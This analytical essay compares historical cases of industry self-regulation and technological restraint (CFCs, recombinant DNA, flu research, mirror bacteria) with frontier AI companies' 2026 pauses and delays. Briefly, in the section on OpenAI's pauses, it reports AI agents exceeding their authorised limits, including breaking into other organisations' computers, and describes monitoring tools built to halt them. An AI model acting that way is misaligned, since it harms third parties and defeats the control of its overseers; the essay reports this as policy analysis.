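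The standard they met was modest. A system could qualify by reducing the car's speed somewhat in tests at up to 25 miles an hour, and it did not have to detect pedestrians. In 2024 the government issued a much tougher rule. Cars sold from 2029 must avoid hitting the vehicle in front at up to 62 miles an hour and brake for pedestrians even in the dark. The carmakers' trade association sued to overturn the rule.

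The Net-Zero Banking Alliance asked more of its members. Banks founded it in 2021 with United Nations support, promising to bring the emissions they finance into line with net zero by 2050, and it grew to more than 140 members. But Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that European banks with climate commitments did not cut their lending to polluting industries any more than other banks did. The banks that made commitments also tended to be those that already lent the most to these industries, much as dirtier chemical companies had joined Responsible Care.

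Republican officials in several American states had begun investigating whether the Net-Zero Banking Alliance broke competition law. The largest American banks left around the end of 2024, after Donald Trump's election victory. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway. The alliance closed in October 2025.

### A wider count

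A handful of well-known cases may not be typical. *Using regulation as a last resort?* (McCarthy and Morling, 2015), the broadest survey, reviewed more than 150 voluntary environmental schemes from around the world. Both men were economists at the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, which carried out and published the research. Nobody outside the charity seems to have asked for the review, though three outside academics read a draft. The British government's policy at the time was to regulate only as a last resort, and the RSPB wanted evidence on whether that was wise.

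The RSPB's *Getting the balance right between carrots, sticks and belief* found that more than 80 percent of the voluntary schemes it reviewed did badly on at least one measure of performance. Most set fairly unambitious targets. Howe (2015), in *Voluntary schemes not an alternative to regulation*, adds that many schemes missed even these targets and that many attracted few participants.

The 80 percent figure sounds worse than it is. If a review used three unrelated measures and 42 percent of schemes did badly on each, about 80 percent would do badly on at least one. Many laws presumably would too. The RSPB also campaigns for environmental regulation, so it had an interest in the result. McCarthy, in *Voluntary schemes cannot replace environmental regulation*, draws a fairly moderate conclusion, that regulation can't solve every problem but governments should not treat it as a last resort.

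### Promising enough to keep the law away

Companies often make voluntary promises because they fear regulation. Two months before carmakers promised to fit automatic brakes, consumer advocates formally asked the government to make them compulsory. The government refused in 2017, partly because of the carmakers' promise.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed an economic theory of such promises. In their theory, people have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so companies can prevent a law by offering slightly less than it would give.

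The pizza town from earlier illustrates this. Suppose a speed limit would give the families safety worth £90 a day, and campaigning for it would cost them the equivalent of £30 a day. They would gain £60 overall, so they have a reason to campaign. But if the shops slow down enough by themselves to give the families safety worth £60, a speed limit would add only £30, which the cost of campaigning would cancel out, so the families don't campaign. They are as well off as if they had campaigned and won the speed limit, and the shops can still drive a little faster than it would have allowed.

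Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a promise that forestalls a law can be better for both sides once we count what people would have spent on politics. Companies offer more when people can organise more easily. If campaigning cost the families £80 a day, the shops would need to offer only £10 worth of safety, but if the families formed an association that cut the cost to £10, the shops would have to offer £80 worth.

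The paper also tests this idea with data on toxic releases. It treats growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that stricter regulation has become more likely, and finds that companies then release less. This supports the theory, though people in places with many conservationists might also pressure companies directly, as customers or neighbours.

A promise made to avoid a law may not last once the threat of one has passed. The shops in the example slow down because the families could start campaigning at any time. If the families disband their association, the shops can speed up again. Something similar may have happened to Britain's salt targets after 2011.

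The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reports that American power companies opposed federal rules on toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 an earth dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash sludge.

Governments may also be able to improve companies' behaviour without threatening them. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* concludes that monitoring can work better than the threat of a law. That fits the carmakers, whose progress was published every year. But monitoring works by embarrassing companies or losing them customers, so it helps less when the people whose opinions matter to a company aren't paying attention.

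### Why the number of members matters

The threat of a law and the damage from one company's accident both affect a whole industry, so each company can leave the effort of preventing them to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) places this problem at the centre of self-regulation. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on safety to save its industry $1 billion in lost reputation. If the industry has five companies of equal size, the company gets back $200 million, so the spending pays. If it has 160, the company gets back only about $6 million, so it would rather leave the spending to another company.

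An industry with many members therefore needs some way to punish those that don't comply. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may follow a code voluntarily only if someone enforces it against the few that would otherwise free-ride.

Expulsion is the obvious punishment, but it deters a company only if membership is worth a lot. A nuclear company that left INPO might have lost its insurance. A bank that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance lost little, and in America leaving eased some of the political pressure on it. Expulsion also leaves the careless company in business under no code at all, and when it has an accident the public will still blame the whole industry. This may be one reason the chemical association preferred to treat its members gently.

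A scheme that members can easily leave cannot be both strict and large. The banking alliance relaxed its rules to keep its members and lost many of them anyway. A scheme that accepts everyone, like Responsible Care, will include companies that join mainly to improve their reputation.

The main schemes differ on all of these points:

| Scheme | Members | Who checks | Cost of falling short | Threat of law | Does one failure hurt all? | Result |
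|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | About 160 companies by 1996 | The members themselves | Pressure from other members | Moderate | Yes | Fewer accidents, but no less pollution than non-members |
| INPO | 26 companies in 2010 | INPO and staff from other plants | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure | Strong, with a regulator in place | Yes, very much | Much safer plants, but nobody to compare them with |
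| 33/50 | About 1,300 companies | Anyone, from public data | Bad publicity | Moderate | Only slightly | Releases more than halved, for disputed reasons |
| Salt targets to 2010 | Large food companies | A government agency | Bad publicity | Moderate | Only slightly | Intake fell by about 15% |
| Automatic brakes | 20 carmakers | A government agency and an insurers' institute | Bad publicity | Moderate | Only slightly | At least 95% of new cars by 2023 |
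| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | More than 140 banks at its peak | Mostly the banks themselves | Very little | Weak, and some officials attacked the promise | Only slightly | Closed in 2025 |

The table has too few cases, with too many differences between them, to prove which feature matters most. The salt and brake promises did fairly well without any serious punishment. Both had clear targets and someone outside the industry to measure progress, and neither cost the companies much. A strong regulator seems more important when safety is expensive, as it was for the nuclear companies.

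Frontier AI has some of the features that helped INPO. It has few companies, and a disaster at one would probably bring public anger and new laws down on the rest. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy or inherently dangerous, and many people now see AI that way. But the nuclear companies were not competing for customers, and they had a regulator that could close their plants.

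Companies in the successful schemes also agreed to make the same products more safely. The carmakers didn't promise to sell fewer cars, and INPO didn't ask anyone to build fewer reactors. But an AI company that agrees to delay a more powerful model gives up some of its main business for a while. The banking alliance came closest to requiring that sacrifice, since its members would eventually have had to turn away profitable borrowers, and it lasted four and a half years.

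## When have people held back a whole technology?

People have occasionally stopped a line of research or abandoned a product altogether, rather than just making it safer. In most cases, they had little money at stake. The main exception is the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which succeeded partly because the largest producer expected to profit from the ban.

### The recombinant DNA pause

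In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. The biochemist Paul Berg, who had planned such an experiment himself, met a small group of colleagues in April 1974, and in July they asked scientists everywhere to pause some experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other recombinant DNA research could continue.

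Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the seven-month pause as "universally observed". In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the meeting led to official guidelines in 1976. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, could withdraw money from laboratories that ignored them. Officials later relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested that the work was safer than feared.

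The scientists gave up some months of work and perhaps the chance to publish first, but not the profits. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and the patent eventually brought in about $255 million. The first important product, human insulin from bacteria, did not go on sale until 1982, so a delay of a few months made little difference to anyone's income. The pause also had a natural end, because everyone knew the meeting was coming.

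### Babies with edited genes

If a scientist edits the genes of an embryo, the child can pass the change on to descendants who never agreed to it. By December 2015, the CRISPR editing tool had made this kind of editing much easier. That month, an international summit of scientists declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until the safety questions had been settled and society broadly agreed, but the summit had no power to enforce this.

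Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to protect them from HIV. A few foreign scientists had known about his plans but not made them public. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

No other scientist is known to have followed him, and dozens of countries prohibit the practice. Grace considers this notable because countries have held back without an explicit agreement, even though edited children might make them more competitive. But that advantage would take decades to arrive, and nobody knows how large it would be. Most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can also already test their embryos and choose a healthy one without editing. Even so, investors have started to show interest. In 2025 the American start-up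 Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

### Three attempts to stop risky flu research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, working separately, altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers promised to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to about a year, then resumed in countries that had decided on their safety rules.

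In October 2014, after several accidents at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review proposals case by case.

The U.S. government has since stopped such funding again. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says nobody should do certain kinds of research "in any circumstance", at home or abroad. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, understands it to cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Offenders risk losing federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

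This restraint can reduce safety as well as limit what scientists learn. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports experts' concern that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who want tighter rules also fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion.

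Each of the first two pauses ended without agreement on whether the experiments were worth the risk, and the dispute came back. The government could impose the later two because it funded so much of the work. It doesn't have that leverage over frontier AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers.

### Bacteria that nobody has built

Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, most antibiotics would probably not work on it, and the viruses that limit natural bacteria might not infect it.

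In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries urged that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of these scientists had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field. They gave up that ambition but little else. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but that chemists may be able to produce enough of them without any bacteria. It puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away.

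The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave countries a strategic advantage when experts raised the alarm. No company has a mirror-bacteria product to defend, and no government has a stockpile.

Even so, there was no binding global ban on creating mirror organisms in the autumn of 2026. A UNESCO committee had called for a worldwide moratorium, and the US policy of July bars federal money for creating them, but many funding restrictions do not cover privately funded work. Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Some would forbid making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it would be an important step towards a whole organism. Others want useful research on mirror molecules to go as far as it can. The restraint remains untested because nobody has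 yet had to refuse to take the last step.

### DuPont defends its product

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and helped to make insulating foam. They were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer.

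*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the response of DuPont, which had more than half of American capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1975 the company pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also asked for a delay of two or three years before any regulation, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

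Johnson Wax, which bought CFCs for its spray cans, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them. Other large firms followed, and the US government then banned most such uses. European governments largely let their own producers continue. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the US ban. The ban also left them with too many factories and little power to raise prices.

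*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s. It found several, but they were either too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s, new estimates of ozone damage were much lower, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in more regulation. DuPont stopped funding the search. No customer would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal and cheap.

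### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1985 British scientists reported a large and unexpected hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's own scientists calculated that if CFC production kept growing, it would cause significant ozone loss under almost any assumptions. In September 1986 the company backed a worldwide limit. It still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but argued that limiting them would be prudent and that only joint action by many countries would work. It added that substitutes could be ready in about five years if companies had a reason to make them.

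A limit on CFCs would provide that reason. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. If customers bought half as much at five times the price, revenue would be two and a half times as high. Few companies could make the new chemicals, so profit margins would also be higher. Most customers could afford the change. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a chemical that cost ten times as much would add only $18 to its price.

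European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a breakthrough in finding substitutes for CFCs. DuPont supported a treaty only if it gave the Europeans no advantage. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20 percent by 1994 and another 30 percent by 1999, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a country could not easily stay out and take over the market.

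DuPont resisted deeper cuts for a few more months. Its chairman wrote to senators on 4 March 1988 that the company stood by its 1975 pledge but that the evidence did not yet justify drastic reductions. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile account, stresses this letter. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* quotes an environmental lawyer who called this a late conversion but better than none.

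In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries. The treaty has since halted 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

DuPont seems to have needed both the danger and the commercial opportunity before it turned away from CFCs. Its executives insisted that science alone had decided the matter, and one testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the announcement. That may be true of that week, but the company had already chosen its direction in 1986, when it knew what substitutes might earn. European companies had much the same science and resisted for longer. Profit alone doesn't explain the decision either. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s,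 yet DuPont dropped its search for substitutes and resumed it only when the ozone hole made regulation likely.

The opportunity was smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms started cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for a new chemical, and Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because they could not afford to develop substitutes.

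### The ban that the Soviet Union broke

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers considered germs unreliable in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging a weapon that poorer countries could afford.

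The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

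The Soviet Union could cheat on the ban on biological weapons for nearly two decades because a factory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. The United States lost little by keeping to the ban, since it did not rely on biological weapons for its defence. But an AI company that kept an agreement to go slowly could lose its customers to a rival that secretly broke it.

### How frontier AI compares

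| Case | Private gain from going ahead | Visibility of the harm | Capable actors | Substitute | Ease of detecting a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small at first, large later | Low, since nobody had come to harm | A growing number of laboratories | Other experiments | Moderate, because scientists publish |
| Gene-edited babies | Uncertain and slow | Low, and it may take years to appear | Many laboratories and clinics | Embryo testing, for most couples | Hard until someone reveals a birth |
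| More transmissible flu | Small, mainly grants and papers | Low until an accident | Specialised laboratories in several countries | Safer studies, in part | Hard |
| Mirror bacteria | Very small | Low, since none exist | None yet | Chemical synthesis | Uncertain |
| CFCs | Billions of dollars a year | High after 1985 | Fewer than six major producers | Yes, and potentially profitable | Fairly easy |
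| Biological weapons | Military advantage, not profit | High in war, low while a programme is secret | Many governments | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Very hard |
| Frontier AI | Tens of billions of dollars a year | High for everyday harms, low for catastrophe | A few companies, with others close behind | Only in part | Easy for large data centres, hard for what happens inside |

AI offers much larger private gains than any of the other cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year in the late 1980s, or roughly $7 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone took in more than twice that in the first half of 2026. CFCs made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI.

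AI's harm is also harder to see than the ozone hole was. Newspapers could print a picture of the hole while the damage was still limited enough to repair. People can see AI's part in fraud or cyberattacks, but they might get no such early warning of a loss of human control.

The small number of frontier AI companies should make agreement easier, as it did for CFCs. But DuPont, unlike these companies, had no reason to fear that a rival would use a three-month lead to dominate the industry. More companies also tend to become able to build a given model as chips and methods improve.

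AI has nothing like the substitutes that made a ban attractive to DuPont. Narrow systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, could provide some of the medical benefits with less danger, but they would not satisfy a business that wants software to do most of an employee's job. If regulators demanded strong proof of safety, though, companies that were good at providing it could take customers from competitors, much as DuPont hoped to gain from its research. Smaller companies might then lose out, as the small CFC producers did.

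Scientists can detect illegal CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned type had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The government cracked down and emissions fell. A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether its computers are serving customers or training a more powerful model, and in this respect AI is closer to biological weapons than to CFCs.

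### Slowing a technology or banning one use

In several of these cases, people held back one use of a technology but went on developing the rest. Doctors use gene editing to treat sickle-cell disease, and drug companies work on mirror molecules. Countries that renounced biological weapons still study germs. These precedents support rules against particular uses of AI, such as designing weapons, but they give little evidence about whether anyone could slow the development of more capable models.

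The 1974 pause is a better precedent for slowing AI, because scientists delayed promising work until they had agreed on precautions. The flu pauses also delayed research, though only in one small area. The Montreal Protocol showed that governments can impose a timetable on a whole industry and tighten it as evidence arrives, though it did not slow a developing technology.

Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days for each new frontier model would be much shorter than the seven-month pause that began in 1974. But AI companies would have to hold back every such model, delaying new revenue each time, whereas Berg's colleagues had to hold back only once.

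### Is AI too valuable to hold back?

Grace argues that restraint is quite ordinary. She lists nuclear power, geoengineering and several kinds of medical research among the valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. She also suspects that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

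People neglected penicillin in the 1930s despite its value, but nobody was trying to restrain it. Investors, by contrast, have noticed AI's value and are spending enormous sums on it. The other cases on Grace's list refute the claim that people always build whatever they can, but they don't show that people can hold back something with AI's commercial appeal.

The obvious reply to Grace is that none of these technologies offered gains as large and as quick as AI's, and the history of nuclear weapons supports it. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government not to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. But the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and President Truman went ahead a few months later. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. The experts' moral objections were not enough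 to stop a technology that promised a decisive advantage over a rival.

Under a common rule, a company would give up only some months of revenue, not the whole value of AI. DuPont accepted a limit on CFCs once its rivals faced the same limit and it could expect to earn money afterwards. The Soviet Union also agreed to a common rule, but broke it because it saw a military advantage and had little fear of inspectors.

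Grace argues that nobody gains by winning a race to disaster, but this will restrain companies only if they believe the danger is that great. DuPont's executives took twelve years to accept that CFCs needed a worldwide limit, and by then the damage to the ozone layer was visible in satellite data.

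## What have AI companies done when restraint cost them something?

AI companies have promised restraint many times, and in 2026 some of them also held back models or training. To judge each case, we need to know what the company gave up, whether outsiders could verify it, how long the restraint lasted and whether rivals followed. A company that gives up nothing may only be doing what suits it. And if nobody can verify a company's restraint, its rivals have little reason to trust it enough to slow down too.

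### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. Their promises included testing models before release and protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

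A company that scored zero may have guarded its weights without disclosing it, so the public can't tell whether it kept its promise. The commitments also required little restraint, since none of them obliged a company to delay a model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, made more demanding promises. They agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

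In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published, using standards from industries that have managed serious risks for longer. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Even the top-scoring company could have reached 52 percent by copying whichever of the twelve did best on each point.

Companies with a product ready to release have been slow to keep even easy promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google denied the accusation.

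### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' behaviour into account. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic included a similar clause in its policy, arguing that its own model would add little danger once a rival's had already been released. Google wrote that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if other developers adopted similar ones.

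These clauses write the replacement argument into company policy. They have some logic, because a safeguard on one model achieves less when criminals can use another. But suppose three pizza shops each promise to drive slowly unless another shop speeds. If a fourth shop opens and speeds, the first three may all feel released from their promises, even though keeping them would still make the road safer.

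In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a threat to speed up can keep a rival slow. The clauses are unlikely to work as such a threat, because a careless developer that has never promised anything would hardly be deterred by the possibility that OpenAI might loosen its safeguards too.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind was one of the strictest promises in the industry. The pledge had some effect, and in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against weapons-making. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from the most sophisticated insiders.

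As far as outsiders know, the pledge never led to a pause before Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leading companies are so closely matched that Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

A policy can be useful even if the company that wrote it may abandon it, because legislators find it easier to require something that most developers already do. This has made it easier to require tests and risk reports, but not pauses, since for more than two years nobody could point to a pause that the pledge had caused.

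Anthropic held back more visibly in the months after it dropped the pledge than in the years before, which is the opposite of what one would expect from its promises alone.

### Claude and Mythos

Anthropic made its earliest sacrifice for restraint in 2022, when it had a first version of Claude that summer but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. The race started anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and delayed the race by perhaps a few months.

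In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model could find thousands of unpatched security holes in major operating systems and browsers, so it withheld the model from the public. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Anthropic gave around forty companies access instead, and that an unauthorised group got in through a contractor the same day. The restriction still gave defenders some time to repair their software before every criminal could use the model.

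Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but they had only Anthropic's word that it had been ready since February. They also can't easily tell how much the company gave up. Amodei thinks it lost a good part of its lead. But the news aggregator Particle News reported around the beginning of June that customer demand had strained Anthropic's computing capacity. A company short of capacity loses less by keeping a large model off the market, because it would struggle to serve the extra customers.

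Rivals copied this form of restraint, at least in part. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages as early as 2019, so Anthropic did not invent the practice. Staged release is fairly easy to copy because a company can charge its first partners while everyone else waits.

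### Who took the Pentagon's work?

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million when it refused to allow every lawful use of its models. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which discourages defence contractors from using its models. Anthropic challenged the government in court and said the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The dispute did no obvious damage to Anthropic's sales. Particle News put the company's annualised revenue at roughly $14 billion in February and $47 billion by about the end of May. At the February rate, the whole contract was worth about five days' revenue. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of the dispute, so Anthropic may even have gained customers. We can't know how much faster the company would have grown with the government's goodwill.

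Anthropic remained exposed to political retaliation. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, the company warned investors in October that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, visa decisions that affect its staff and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing.

OpenAI took over at least some of the work. Within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, it announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the wording about all lawful purposes that Anthropic had refused, but said the agreement also ruled out the surveillance and autonomous weapons Anthropic had objected to. If the agreement does rule them out, Anthropic's refusal may have helped set a minimum its replacement had to meet. If the limits are looser in practice, the refusal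 mostly changed which company supplied the government, much as George's refusal would have changed only who worked in the weapons laboratory.

### OpenAI stops and starts

OpenAI paused some of its work in August and September 2026 after its AI agents had repeatedly gone beyond what they were allowed to do, including by breaking into other organisations' computers. For two weeks in August, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for success) on models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after that run started.

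The September pause was broader. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and use that involved tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

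OpenAI gave up the sales of a nearly finished product, GPT-6.1, but it had released the successor, Astra 6.2, by early December, so customers waited about two months at most. Outsiders could confirm that GPT-6.1 never went on sale, but not that any computers had stopped training.

OpenAI's pauses were partly what almost any sensible business would do after finding a dangerous fault, even if it lost sales. Its agents had already harmed other organisations, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and tougher regulation. The pauses are good evidence that a company will stop to repair a fault it has noticed, but weaker evidence of whether it would slow down because of a danger that has not yet appeared.

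Anthropic had incidents of its own that summer and also paused some training. Both companies built tools to catch such behaviour sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's tool alerts staff within 30 minutes and automatically stops the model's activity if nobody resolves the alert in time.

Altman also ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The delay may protect managers from pressure over quarterly results for a while, but it does not by itself slow any research.

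### Moving people and computers to safety

Safety work can also take a company's best engineers and computers away from other projects. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. The team broke up less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and unnamed insiders told reporters that it had never received the promised share. OpenAI had not published figures that outsiders could use to check.

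Anthropic's staff transfers seem to have been more substantial. Beginning in April 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Axios reports that some teams stopped developing new features and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could go back. The 100 or more employees Anthropic began to move in November include senior technical leaders.

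Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are roughly 2 percent of its staff. The sacrifice was larger than that share suggests, because many of them came from the few teams that make models more capable, and a leading researcher is much harder to replace than an average employee. But Anthropic did not say how long they would stay in their new roles, and outsiders have no list of who moved.

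Some of this work would have been worth doing for profit alone. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures protect valuable models from competitors and could also keep criminals from getting dangerous ones.

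### The six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model but, unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was not prompted by an incident, according to Amodei. He says Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model's behaviour fits human intentions and values. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

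Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. The company can also use the computers meant for pretraining to serve customers or do other research. But if its closest rival is three months behind, the six-week delay would halve Anthropic's lead.

A critic at Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to begin. He still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had told investors in October that it had chosen to delay a new base model for more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. He assumes this was the same delay, which is likely given the dates and stated reasons.

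Someone with access inside the company could determine whether the delay was real by looking at the training schedule. Amodei says Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access like an employee's. If they confirmed the original and new dates, rivals would have much better reason to believe the company had delayed.

The delay also partly meets a challenge from David Sacks, a former Trump official. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their appeals were just a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. A six-week delay is short, but a company that only wanted rules for others would offer less.

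### Fourteen days without the newest model

Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors is harder to judge, because safety research is exempt and researchers can keep using older models for everything else.

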